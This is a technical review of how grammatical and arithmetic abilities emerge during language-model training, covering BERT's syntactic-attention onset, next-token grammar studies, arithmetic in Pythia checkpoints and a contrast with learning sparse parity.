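
Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model, with three random seeds on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. The analysis stops at step 300,000, after about 39 billion tokens, because longer runs often became unstable.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps (2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). UAS jumped first, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply later in the same drop. The researchers call the jump in UAS the structure onset and the rise in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, BLiMP accuracy rose only from 74% to 75%, while the loss fell from 1.77 to 1.55 nats.

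The period before the breaks differed from the plateau in parity because a masked model can lower its loss from the start by learning which words are common. Its predictions are therefore better than chance long before it learns grammar. The BLiMP average also combines sets whose accuracy changed in different directions. Accuracy on most sets clearly improved at the capabilities onset, but on some it had first fallen at the structure onset.

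At the structure onset, when attention jumped, the models' average score on GLUE also rose abruptly. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks that a model learns with a little extra training. Scores on most of the individual tasks rose sharply too.

Both breaks were still clear when Chen and colleagues used metrics that can register small increases, so strict scoring does not explain either one. They replaced UAS with the average attention weight on the correct neighbour, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + p̄), where p and p̄ are the probabilities for the acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

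The researchers also considered whether the optimiser had started taking larger steps, which would fit ordinary learning into fewer updates. The learning rate had finished its initial increase by step 10,000, well before the breaks. The breaks also remained when the horizontal axis showed the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values or the approximate length of the path they had travelled.

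The MultiBERTs, a separate set of BERT runs, partly confirm this result. In the five runs with checkpoints saved during training, UAS rose steeply and levelled off within 20,000 steps, slightly earlier than in the main experiment. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which break came first.

The 25 finished MultiBERTs are also a reason to doubt that syntactic attention produces grammatical ability, since models with higher UAS had neither lower loss nor higher BLiMP accuracy. However, a model may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and all 25 may have reached it. In models that Chen and colleagues trained to have more syntactic attention, the capabilities onset came before UAS had levelled off, which supports the idea of a threshold.

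### Training without syntactic attention

To test whether the attention pattern matters, Chen and colleagues added a penalty or reward for it to the training loss:

total loss = masked-token loss + λ × (sum of γ over all parent–child pairs)

γ(i, j) = largest attention weight from i to j in any head + largest from j to i in any head

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. If the largest attention weights between "noisy" and "parade" are 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, γ is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001 the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. Because γ uses the largest weight in any head, moving the same attention to a different head doesn't reduce the penalty. An automatic parser identified the parent–child pairs in the training text.

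The results, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

With suppression throughout, neither onset was clearly visible, and the models ended up worse at both grammar and prediction. They trailed ordinary models on BLiMP by 7 points at step 100,000 and 13 points at step 300,000. Both gaps are slightly less than twice their standard errors, so their exact size is uncertain.

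Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that BERT needs syntactic attention for the sudden improvement and for part of what BLiMP tests. They conclude more broadly that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but models with it suppressed still scored well above 50% on BLiMP, so they could make many of the distinctions some other way. Promoting syntactic attention made little difference to BLiMP accuracy and greatly increased the loss, so attending to the right words is not enough by itself.

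The penalty may also have suppressed more than syntactic attention. Grammatical neighbours are often close together, so a model that avoids attending to them will attend less to nearby words in general, as the suppressed models did. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically related. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the important factor could be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than the attention pattern itself.

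When the researchers moved the structure onset by changing how long the penalty lasted, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of events in an ordinary run, where two unrelated changes might occur in that order by chance.

### A competing way to predict words

The suppressed models' loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, long before the main drop in ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues call this break the alternative strategy onset. For a while, the suppressed models predicted hidden words better than the ordinary models did.

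The researchers tested the models on text fragments of different lengths, each with one token hidden, to identify the strategy. The suppressed models improved first on the longest fragments and later on shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how far away a word was. The researchers think these models relied on the general content of a passage. For example, if a page mentions drums, costumes and crowds, "parade" becomes a better guess wherever those words appear.

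The two strategies seem to compete. Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made the structure onset earlier and the jump in UAS larger. At step 100,000, these models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones, but the difference disappeared by step 300,000. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump until there was no clear break. A model that went through the alternative strategy onset did not later go through the structure onset.

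Models did worse on every measure when the penalty was removed during the change to the alternative strategy, at around 6,000 steps, than when it was removed earlier or later. The pattern was much the same when the researchers tested each model exactly 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so the worse results were not simply due to having less time to recover.

In sparse parity, only the full set of hidden bits predicts the label, so the network has no useful second strategy. BERT, by contrast, can lower its loss in at least two ways, and the one it learns first affects whether it learns the other. Competition between strategies, as well as the difficulty of syntax, could therefore delay syntax learning.

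### How much text the heads need

The amount of different text also determines whether syntactic attention appears. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained four-layer BERT models on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. They repeated each set many times during training, with the same tokens masked every time. The largest set has only about 7.7 million tokens and was repeated about 43 times in 10,000 steps.

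Models trained on small sets soon began to memorise the text and did not develop syntactic attention, while UAS jumped during training on larger sets. Final UAS also rose sharply over a limited range of set sizes, and the four most common grammatical relations improved at about the same size. The jump during training still happened when the researchers halved the learning rate or raised it up to fourfold.

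Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simpler task, in which attention heads have to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. The informative tokens share a hidden direction, and a head succeeds by aligning with it. With unlimited fresh data, the alignment m at first grows exponentially:

m(t) = m(0) × e^(Ct)

where C measures how strongly the loss favours alignment near the starting point. If m starts at 0.001, it takes as long to go from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1. Halfway to an alignment of 10%, the head has reached only 1%, and an ordinary chart would show almost no change. Catteau and colleagues derived that, in certain limits, 1/C determines both how long the heads take to align and how much data they need.

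If BERT's heads grow this way, they make hidden progress before the structure onset, growing exponentially as they would on a parity with two hidden bits. Even the continuous attention measure could miss the early growth. To check, one could save checkpoints often, subtract the starting level from the attention to grammatical neighbours, and plot the logarithm of the difference. A straight line before the jump would suggest steady exponential growth, while a sudden upward bend would mean that the growth rate had increased.

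Chen and colleagues found one internal measure that fell steeply just before the structure onset, the intrinsic dimension of BERT's sentence representations. This is roughly the number of independent ways in which the representations vary. It rose between the two onsets and then fell again. But it declined for most of training, so a fall would be a poor warning of syntactic attention in particular.

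### Agreement and other grammar in next-token models

Grammar can also improve quickly in models that predict the next token. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models matched verbs to their subjects when another noun came between them. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet".

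Through step 512, all 11 models scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the ten runs with 410 million parameters had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 99.0%. The scoring makes this jump look larger than it was, because a model got credit only if it got both sentences in a pair right. At steps 256 and 512, the models always ranked the singular verb higher, so they scored close to zero even though they got about half of the individual sentences right. There is only one public checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, so the improvement could also have been fairly gradual.

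The internal mechanism kept changing after the models had learned agreement. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in the last layer at first carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. In most runs, controlling agreement also required fewer neurons later in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a related change in the same model, from features that detect particular tokens to features that detect more general grammatical categories, such as plural nouns.

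These changes are a problem for progress measures built from the finished model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a measure based on the final model's main head would have risen mostly after the model had learned agreement, and would have missed the heads that handled agreement at the time of the jump.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked more closely at the start of training. They trained small next-token models for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens in total, and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps. As well as accuracy, they recorded the log-likelihood margin, which is the log probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one. Here are their results for two grammatical contrasts:

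| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun margin | −1.87 | −2.34 | −1.61 | −0.82 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 3.12 |
| Determiner–noun accuracy | 21% | 17% | 28% | 44% | 70% | 72% | 90% |
| Subject–verb margin | −0.05 | −0.26 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.89 | 2.63 |
| Subject–verb accuracy | 54% | 51% | 57% | 64% | 70% | 82% | 90% |

The determiner–noun pairs contrast phrases such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". At first, the model preferred the wrong sentence in about four pairs out of five. From step 200 to step 500, the margin rose by 0.7 to 1.1 every 100 steps, while accuracy did not pass 50% until after step 400. Someone tracking the margin could have predicted the improvement. On subject–verb agreement, accuracy and the margin both rose fairly steadily from step 200. The training loss fell smoothly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at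 step 2,000, with no change that indicated when either skill would improve.

The researchers also divided the pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "this sketch", occurred in the training text. On pairs whose phrase did occur, the models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier, depending on the contrast and the seed. This suggests that the models could judge familiar phrases before they learned a more general pattern. But familiar phrases may also contain more common words, which would make those pairs easier anyway. The researchers compared the result with random splits of the same sizes, but this does not rule out that explanation.

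The study analysed only five of the 67 BLiMP sets. To qualify, a set had to start with low accuracy and reach at least 80% within the run, among other requirements. The results therefore show what some grammatical improvements look like but not how common they are.

Muckatira and colleagues also found that one head's average attention from the noun to its determiner rose by 0.81 between step 100 and the point where accuracy on the unfamiliar determiner–noun pairs reached 80%. For the subject–verb pairs in the table, the largest increase in any head was 0.35. Next-token models therefore also develop heads that attend to grammatically relevant words, but comparing two checkpoints doesn't show whether they developed suddenly.

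### Errors that appear early and stay

Some wrong grammatical preferences persist through training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tracked its preferences on all 67 BLiMP sets. On 34 sets, the model preferred the acceptable sentences on average both early and late in training. On nine, it preferred the unacceptable sentences early but the acceptable ones late. On the other 24, it preferred the unacceptable sentences at both stages.

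The researchers suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow which, and that these word pairs can favor an unacceptable sentence over an acceptable one. In one of their examples, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large collection of American English. A model that relies mainly on adjacent words will therefore score the unacceptable sentence higher.

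The researchers judged that this explanation fits 12 of the 14 persistently wrong sets where they could apply it, and all 30 of the consistently right ones. They judged by inspecting the sentences and had not yet built a word-pair model to test their judgements. If they are right, much of BLiMP can be solved without syntax, which would help explain why Chen and colleagues' suppressed models still scored above chance.

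Manna and colleagues also argue that the model settles many of its grammatical preferences in a critical period around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The evidence is weak. One of their two methods for dating a change gives an average date of step 7,351 for the consistently right sets and step 20,367 for the late corrections, while the other gives steps 6,234 and 6,994. Every date from the second method is one of five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750, so some clustering was unavoidable.

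The only run may have been too short to show that errors persist, and a longer one might correct some of them. The learning rate was set to rise for 32,000 steps, but training ended at step 30,800. If the increase was linear, the rate was at only 19% of its planned peak at step 6,000.

### How grammar compares with parity

The grammar results differ greatly in how sudden they are, as measured by the length of the improvement divided by the length of the wait before it. In BERT, the steep loss drop lasted about 10,000 steps after a wait of 20,000, a ratio of 0.5. In the small next-token model, determiner–noun accuracy rose from 17% to 70% over 300 steps after a wait of 200, a ratio of 1.5. For agreement in Pythia, the ratio could be anything up to 2.9 because of missing checkpoints. Even the change in BERT was much less sudden than in the idealised parity network with three hidden bits, where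 almost all the visible improvement came in the last 3% of the time, a ratio of about 0.03.

Results on the output measures also differ between BERT and the small next-token models. BERT's abrupt changes still appear on continuous metrics, as the comparison with sparse parity would require. In the small next-token models, the margin improves well before accuracy looks good, which is partial progress. The models differ in size, data and training objective, and it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

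The biggest difference from parity is that syntactic attention in BERT appears abruptly, whereas the relevant weights in parity grow throughout the plateau. Syntactic attention gives some warning of the improvement on BLiMP, but its own appearance is just as hard to explain. Researchers have yet to find a measure in BERT that changes steadily before syntactic attention appears. Exponential growth of the kind Catteau and colleagues describe is a plausible explanation for the abrupt appearance.

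Partial solutions help with grammar because a model can score above chance by using common word pairs, familiar phrases or the general topic of a passage. These shortcuts can also hurt, either by giving the model a wrong preference or by replacing syntactic attention. In parity, partial solutions neither help nor mislead the learner.

The jump in BERT came at a similar time across the three seeds, unlike in sparse parity. Its timing shifted when Chen and colleagues changed how long they suppressed syntactic attention. In Catteau and colleagues' experiments, whether the jump happened at all depended on the amount of distinct text in the training data.

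Grammar is therefore a weaker match for parity than induction heads are. The BERT experiments are good evidence that one sudden change inside a model can lead to another in its outputs, but they do not show that the first change had been building up unseen. Most of the evidence from next-token models points to gradual improvement through partial solutions.

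## Arithmetic across the checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Arithmetic is one of the best-known examples of a sudden gain between small and large finished models. Within a single training run, the gain looks much more gradual. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, whose larger models slowly learn to add and multiply small numbers and do much better with numbers common in the training text.

### Common numbers come first

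Biderman and colleagues used arithmetic to show one kind of study that the Pythia checkpoints make possible. Their questions had the form "Q: What is 24 times 7? A:", with "plus" instead of "times" for addition. The first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, giving 5,000 questions per operation. They put up to 16 solved examples before each question. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each first number had occurred in the text the model had seen so far, and compared that count with the model's average accuracy on the 50 questions with that first number.

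Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly at addition even late in training and with 16 examples. Strict scoring of multi-token answers can't explain this, because no sum in the test exceeds 149 and Pythia encodes each number up to 520 as a single token.

In larger models, accuracy depended on how common the first number was. For multiplication, Biderman and colleagues report the gap in accuracy between the ten most common first numbers and the ten least common. Here are some of their figures, in percentage points:

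| Step | 13,000 | 39,000 | 65,000 | 91,000 | 117,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, four examples | 13.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| 12 billion, no examples | 5.4 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| 2.8 billion, four examples | 12.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| 2.8 billion, no examples | 8.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion, four examples | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |

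These figures are gaps between two accuracies, so they limit what each accuracy can be. At the end of training, after 300 billion tokens, the largest model had a gap of 75.6 points with four examples. It therefore got at least 75.6% of the multiplication questions with common numbers right, and at most 24.4% of those with rare numbers.

The gap between the two groups grew in every interval for 130,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with one sudden jump. If the model had learned multiplication all at once, both groups would have improved together and the gap would have stayed small.

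Accuracy could still be rising in many small jumps. Suppose a model has to see a number a million times before it can multiply by it, and then learns to do so quickly. A number that occurs 50 times per million tokens would reach that mark after 20 billion tokens, and one that occurs 5 times per million only after 200 billion. Average accuracy over a hundred such numbers would climb smoothly even though accuracy on each number jumped. Testing this would require plotting accuracy separately for each first number, and preferably the probability of the right answer too.

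Biderman and colleagues describe the frequency effect as a phase change after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The multiplication figures support this only in part. Applying the slope-difference formula of Chen and colleagues to the four-example rows, with an interval of 26,000 steps, puts the break for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 65,000, with a difference of 11 points. But that model already had a gap of 34 points at step 39,000, so the effect was present before the break. In the 12-billion-parameter model, growth slowed at step 65,000, and the largest slope difference is only 3.4 points, at step 91,000. That curve is nearly straight until it levels off at the end. The claim also covers addition and trivia questions, for which the researchers give plots but no table.

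It is also unclear whether frequency causes the gap. The most common numbers in text tend to be small or round, such as 1, 2 and 10, and these are the easiest to multiply by. To multiply by 1, a model only has to copy the other number. Each first number accounts for a tenth of the questions in its group, so learning to multiply by 1 would add 10 points to the group's accuracy. That could explain most of the gap at step 13,000 and most of the 1-billion-parameter model's gap throughout its run.

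Changing the training text would separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. Biderman and colleagues changed the text to study gender bias. They retrained models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, using the same text but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, and the models' measured bias shifted. A similar experiment could add text containing a number such as 83 and test whether the model learns to multiply by 83 sooner.

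The solved examples in the prompt also make a large difference. With four of them, the 2.8-billion-parameter model ended with a gap of 66 points, so it could multiply by most of the common numbers. Without examples, the gap was 4 points, and the model probably did badly on both groups, since even with examples it got at most 34% of the rare group right. Anyone who tested this model only without examples would have seen a nearly flat curve and concluded that it never learned to multiply.

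### School problems in the largest Pythia model

The effect of the prompt is also a problem for a second set of results. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tests 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade, taken from the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. A program generates each problem in symbols, so the right answer is known, and GPT-4 turns it into words. GPT-4 then translates the words back into symbols, and the researchers discard the problem if the answer has changed. In a sample they checked by hand, 210 of the 215 problems that had passed this filter matched their symbolic versions.

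Mishra and colleagues gave each problem, along with one solved example, to checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The finished model scored 30% or more on only seven of the 44 skills. After 28,000 steps, or about 59 billion tokens, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5. By step 57,000, or about 120 billion tokens, it scored 37% on that skill. Two first-grade skills were also among its best by then, word problems within 20 and adding three numbers that total up to 20.

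About halfway through training, the model began to do fairly well at evaluating simple expressions with exponents, a sixth-grade skill. There are few squares and cubes of small whole numbers, so the model may have memorised them from text, whereas it has to understand a word problem before solving it.

After 120 billion tokens, the model scored 37% on sums within 5, which does not suggest a breakthrough, though the score depends on both its arithmetic and whether it answers the question at all. Early in training, the model often repeated the question, while by step 57,000 it often produced an answer. A model that repeats the question half the time and gets half of its real answers right scores 25%. If it stops repeating questions, its score doubles to 50% with no improvement in arithmetic.

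The scores are also imprecise. The full set has 4,900 problems, or about 111 per skill, and a score of 37% on 111 problems has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a modest rise between two checkpoints may be noise. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, with the prompt ending just before the answer, would help with both issues.

### The order in which skills appear

Arithmetic has a fairly predictable place among other skills. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on their 91 tasks: four Pythia models, three OLMo-2 models, one OLMo-3 model, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. LLM360 trained Amber mainly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

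The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.64 between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model to 0.93 between some of the OLMo models. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data. The models learned copying first, followed by simple operations on letters and words, picking facts out of a passage, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next. Arithmetic with several steps and other complex reasoning came late.

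The multi-step tasks include "3 + 4, then multiply by 2" and "Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4". The scoring rule alone would make these tasks appear late, because in the main comparison Liu and colleagues dated a task to when accuracy passed 80%. As with answers several tokens long, the chances of getting each part right multiply, so a model needs 89% accuracy per step to reach 80% on a two-step problem and 93% on a three-step problem. A model that slowly improves at single steps will therefore pass 80% later on longer problems, even if it learns nothing new about combining steps.

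The arithmetic tests are also short, with 10 questions in the basic one and 20 in each of the two multi-step ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a 38% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 questions right, so it could pass the threshold early by luck. When Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation was 0.79, so luck doesn't explain the overall order, but it could still change when a model passes the threshold on an individual arithmetic task.

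They also tested whether combined tasks emerge after their parts. One such task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right verb form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either part. In 19, it emerged before one part, and in three it emerged before both. This is reasonable evidence that skills build on one another, but the listed chains of operations involve spelling, word forms and translation, not arithmetic. Ties also count as support, and they are common when checkpoints are far apart.

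Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is about 9,500 Pythia steps. They also say they used about 20 checkpoints per model, which over a run of a trillion tokens would put them 50 billion apart. With either spacing, a skill that took a hundred steps to learn would look the same as one that took several thousand. They say they were interested in the order in which skills appeared, not in how sharply each one did. Their OLMo results place multi-step arithmetic late in that order but do not show whether it came suddenly.

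They found a link between this order and the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged that activity over prompts the model answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, and the researchers could predict the curve of a combined task from the curves of similar tasks. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method can't serve as an early warning, because the averages require a model that already gives some right answers.

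### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons in four language models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, to find out how models calculate. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then produce the answer there. In Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers (roughly 1.5% of each layer) were enough to carry out most of this computation.

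Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even, when both numbers were the same or when the answer had a certain digit in a certain place. No single rule gives the answer, but the right answer satisfies many of them at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics". The rules fitted 91% of the important neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the questions that type covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

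A mechanism of this kind rewards a model for each part it learns. Take 226 − 68, which is 158, and suppose there are 520 possible answers, from 0 to 519, all equally likely at first. Let each rule multiply the weight of the answers that satisfy it by 10. Adding three rules one at a time has this effect:

| Rules learned so far | Probability of 158 | Loss (nats) | Answers tied for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
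| None | 0.2% | 6.3 | 520 |
| Between 150 and 180 | 1.3% | 4.4 | 31 |
| Also ends in 8 | 6.6% | 2.7 | 3 |
| Also has 5 as its tens digit | 26% | 1.4 | 1 |

Each rule lowers the loss by between 1.4 and 1.9 nats. A model that always gives its most likely answer, and picks at random when several are tied, would be right 0.2%, 3%, 33% and then 100% of the time. Accuracy jumps at the end, although the loss falls from the first rule on. In sparse parity, partial solutions don't lower the loss in this way.

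Nikankin and colleagues then traced the rules back through Pythia's training in intervals of 10,000 steps, from the final checkpoint to step 23,000, the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic. Some of the final rule-following neurons already followed the same rules at that point, and the share rose gradually over the rest of the run.

Other neurons followed rules for a time and later stopped mattering. To see how important these were, the researchers tested the model's arithmetic at each checkpoint, first with all the neurons that followed rules at that point and then with only those that were also in the final set. The neurons shared with the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the total effect, so most of the mechanism the model used during training was also part of its final mechanism. This differs from subject–verb agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model,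 where the most important attention head changed after the model had learned the skill.

The researchers also tested whether the rules had replaced a different method of calculation. At each checkpoint, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to questions the model had answered correctly. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, far lower than switching off randomly chosen rule-following neurons did. The rules were therefore the main source of correct answers from step 23,000 on, and Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily rather than abruptly.

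Even the finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It scored 75% on division, but half of the division questions had the answer 0 because the test ignored remainders. Llama 3 8B, by comparison, got 97% of additions right. The neuron experiments used only questions that the Pythia model got right, so they explain its correct answers but not how it would learn to do arithmetic reliably.

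The gradual growth is also an average over thousands of neurons, measured at checkpoints 21 billion tokens apart, so any one neuron could have started following its rule within a few hundred steps. As with the common and rare numbers, many small jumps could add up to a smooth total, although the smooth total rules out one large jump after step 23,000.

Pythia's tokenization of numbers may encourage this piecemeal learning. Each number up to 520 is a single token, so nothing in the tokens for 107 and 117 shows that they end in the same digit, and the model has to learn this from how people use the two numbers in text. The usual school method goes digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might calculate differently.

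### Learning that 107 ends in 7

A model that treats numbers as single tokens can't use a rule about last digits until it has some information about those digits, so its representation of numbers is a natural place to look for early signs of arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. An embedding is the list of values a model first uses to represent a token.

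Taken in numerical order, the embeddings contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Earlier researchers had taken such patterns as a sign that models understand something about the structure of numbers. But Fu and colleagues found the same patterns in every system they tried, including simple word embeddings that predate modern language models, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than their neighbours, so the counts have a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

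To test whether the information was usable, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read properties such as the last digit from a number's embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 on whether a number was odd or even and 85 on its last digit for a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. For an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, the classifier did no better than chance, even though the LSTM's embeddings had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers than the transformer's.

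A model's representations of numbers can have a strong pattern with a period of 2 even when no linear classifier can fully separate odd numbers from even ones. Suppose a model represents each number by a single value, 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. A cut at 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. If the model instead represents each number by the number itself, the odd numbers from 0 to 999 are still exactly 1 higher on average than the even ones, so the pattern is just as strong. But odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut separates them. Fu and colleagues proved in general that no linear classifier can beat chance without the pattern, but that even an arbitrarily strong pattern doesn't guarantee that one can.

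They also changed the training text to find out where the usable information comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the patterns remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Swapping one passage's numbers for another's, which broke the connection between numbers and the words around them, made the classifier much less accurate. Allowing only two numbers in each sequence also made it much less accurate, at least for last digits. The model apparently learns about last digits from both the words around numbers and other numbers nearby.

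The repeating patterns would therefore make a poor progress measure for arithmetic, because they appear even when a model has learned nothing useful about numbers. They are like the previous-token heads in Howe's trap language, which formed whether or not the model could learn to copy. The classifier is a better candidate and would be easy to run on any public checkpoint.

Even usable information about last digits is not enough for arithmetic. The transformer that Fu and colleagues trained had this information after 10 billion tokens, but Pythia models of that size never get good at addition. The models differ in their training text and in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the account of many small rules, in which some rules use the last digit of each number, but knowing those digits does not produce an answer by itself.

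### The first 48 billion tokens

The neuron study begins at step 23,000, after about 48 billion tokens, so it misses the period that matters most for a comparison with parity. Any hidden progress would occur before the model can answer correctly. Steady growth after that point shows only that a model with some ability keeps improving.

A few results come from earlier in training. At step 13,000, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly answered at least 13% of the multiplication questions with common numbers. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, form in Pythia soon after 2 billion tokens, and adding 1 to a number may require little more than these heads. A different transformer had usable information about last digits by 10 billion tokens. Several possible components of arithmetic therefore seem to form early, but none of these results shows how they combine into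 the mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues found.

None of the arithmetic studies described here looked for the rules before step 23,000. The necessary checkpoints are public, including 22 from step 1,000 to step 22,000. At each one, a researcher could record the probability of the right answer, the number of neurons that already follow rules, and the classifier's score on last digits.

As the model learns rules for arithmetic, the probability of the right answer seems more likely to rise than to stay flat as it does at the start of parity training, because even one rule narrows down the possible answers. There could still be a short flat stretch at the start, because rules about the answer depend on attention heads that bring the two numbers together, and those heads are of little use for arithmetic until some rules exist.

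### A weak match for parity

Of the three cases, arithmetic looks least like sparse parity. The clearest difference is that partial solutions help in arithmetic. A model can learn to multiply by common numbers before rare ones, and to estimate the size of an answer before getting its last digit right. A network learning sparse parity has no such easier steps to start with.

The evidence about outputs is less complete. Biderman et al., Mishra et al. and Liu et al. all scored final answers as right or wrong, so their curves can't show how far the probability of the right answer rose before accuracy did. Schaeffer et al. gave partial credit for arithmetic, but only to finished models. Giving partial credit during training is the most obvious missing measurement, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

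The timing of the skill gain also depends on different factors in the two cases. In parity, it depends on the starting weights and the number of bits. In arithmetic, it depends heavily on model size and probably on how frequent the numbers are, and the apparent timing changes with the prompt. There is no good evidence on whether starting weights affect the timing in arithmetic, because the Pythia runs with extra seeds only go up to 410 million parameters, and models of that size can't do the task well enough to compare.

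Partial training runs could fill this gap. Biderman and colleagues used 14,240 A100 chip-hours to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model once. Repeating only the first 23,000 steps would take about 2,300 chip-hours per seed and would also let researchers save checkpoints more often.

Harder mathematics may be a better match for sparse parity. The word problems on which Du and colleagues saw a long flat stretch require a model to understand the text, choose the right operations and carry out several steps correctly, so a model that lacks any one of these abilities will usually get the answer wrong. But with exact-match scoring, a model that got only the first step right would still score zero.

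## Why text often rewards partial solutions

A network learning sparse parity barely improves until it has found all the hidden bits, while a language model can improve at grammar or arithmetic a piece at a time. This difference comes from the training signal, and a small change to the parity task is enough to let a network learn it in pieces too.

### One leap or several steps

Suppose three bits out of n matter, and compare two possible labels:

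parity: y = x₁x₂x₃

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three bits. Multiplying the label by a guess and averaging over random inputs shows what a learner can detect. For the parity, this average is zero for every guess that leaves out any of the three bits.

Multiplying the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages to 1, so a learner can detect the first bit on its own. Multiplying by x₂ gives x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₁x₃, which averages to zero, so the learner can't detect the second bit on its own. But multiplying by x₁x₂ gives x₂ + 1 + x₃, which averages to 1, so a learner that already has the first bit can find the second. With both, it can find the third in the same way.

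The squared error of the best possible prediction shows what each bit is worth:

| Bits the learner can use | Error on the parity | Error on the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 |

With n = 100, a learner that tests guesses one at a time may have to try all 161,700 sets of three bits to find the parity. For the staircase, it needs at most 100 tests for the first bit, 99 for the second and 98 for the third.

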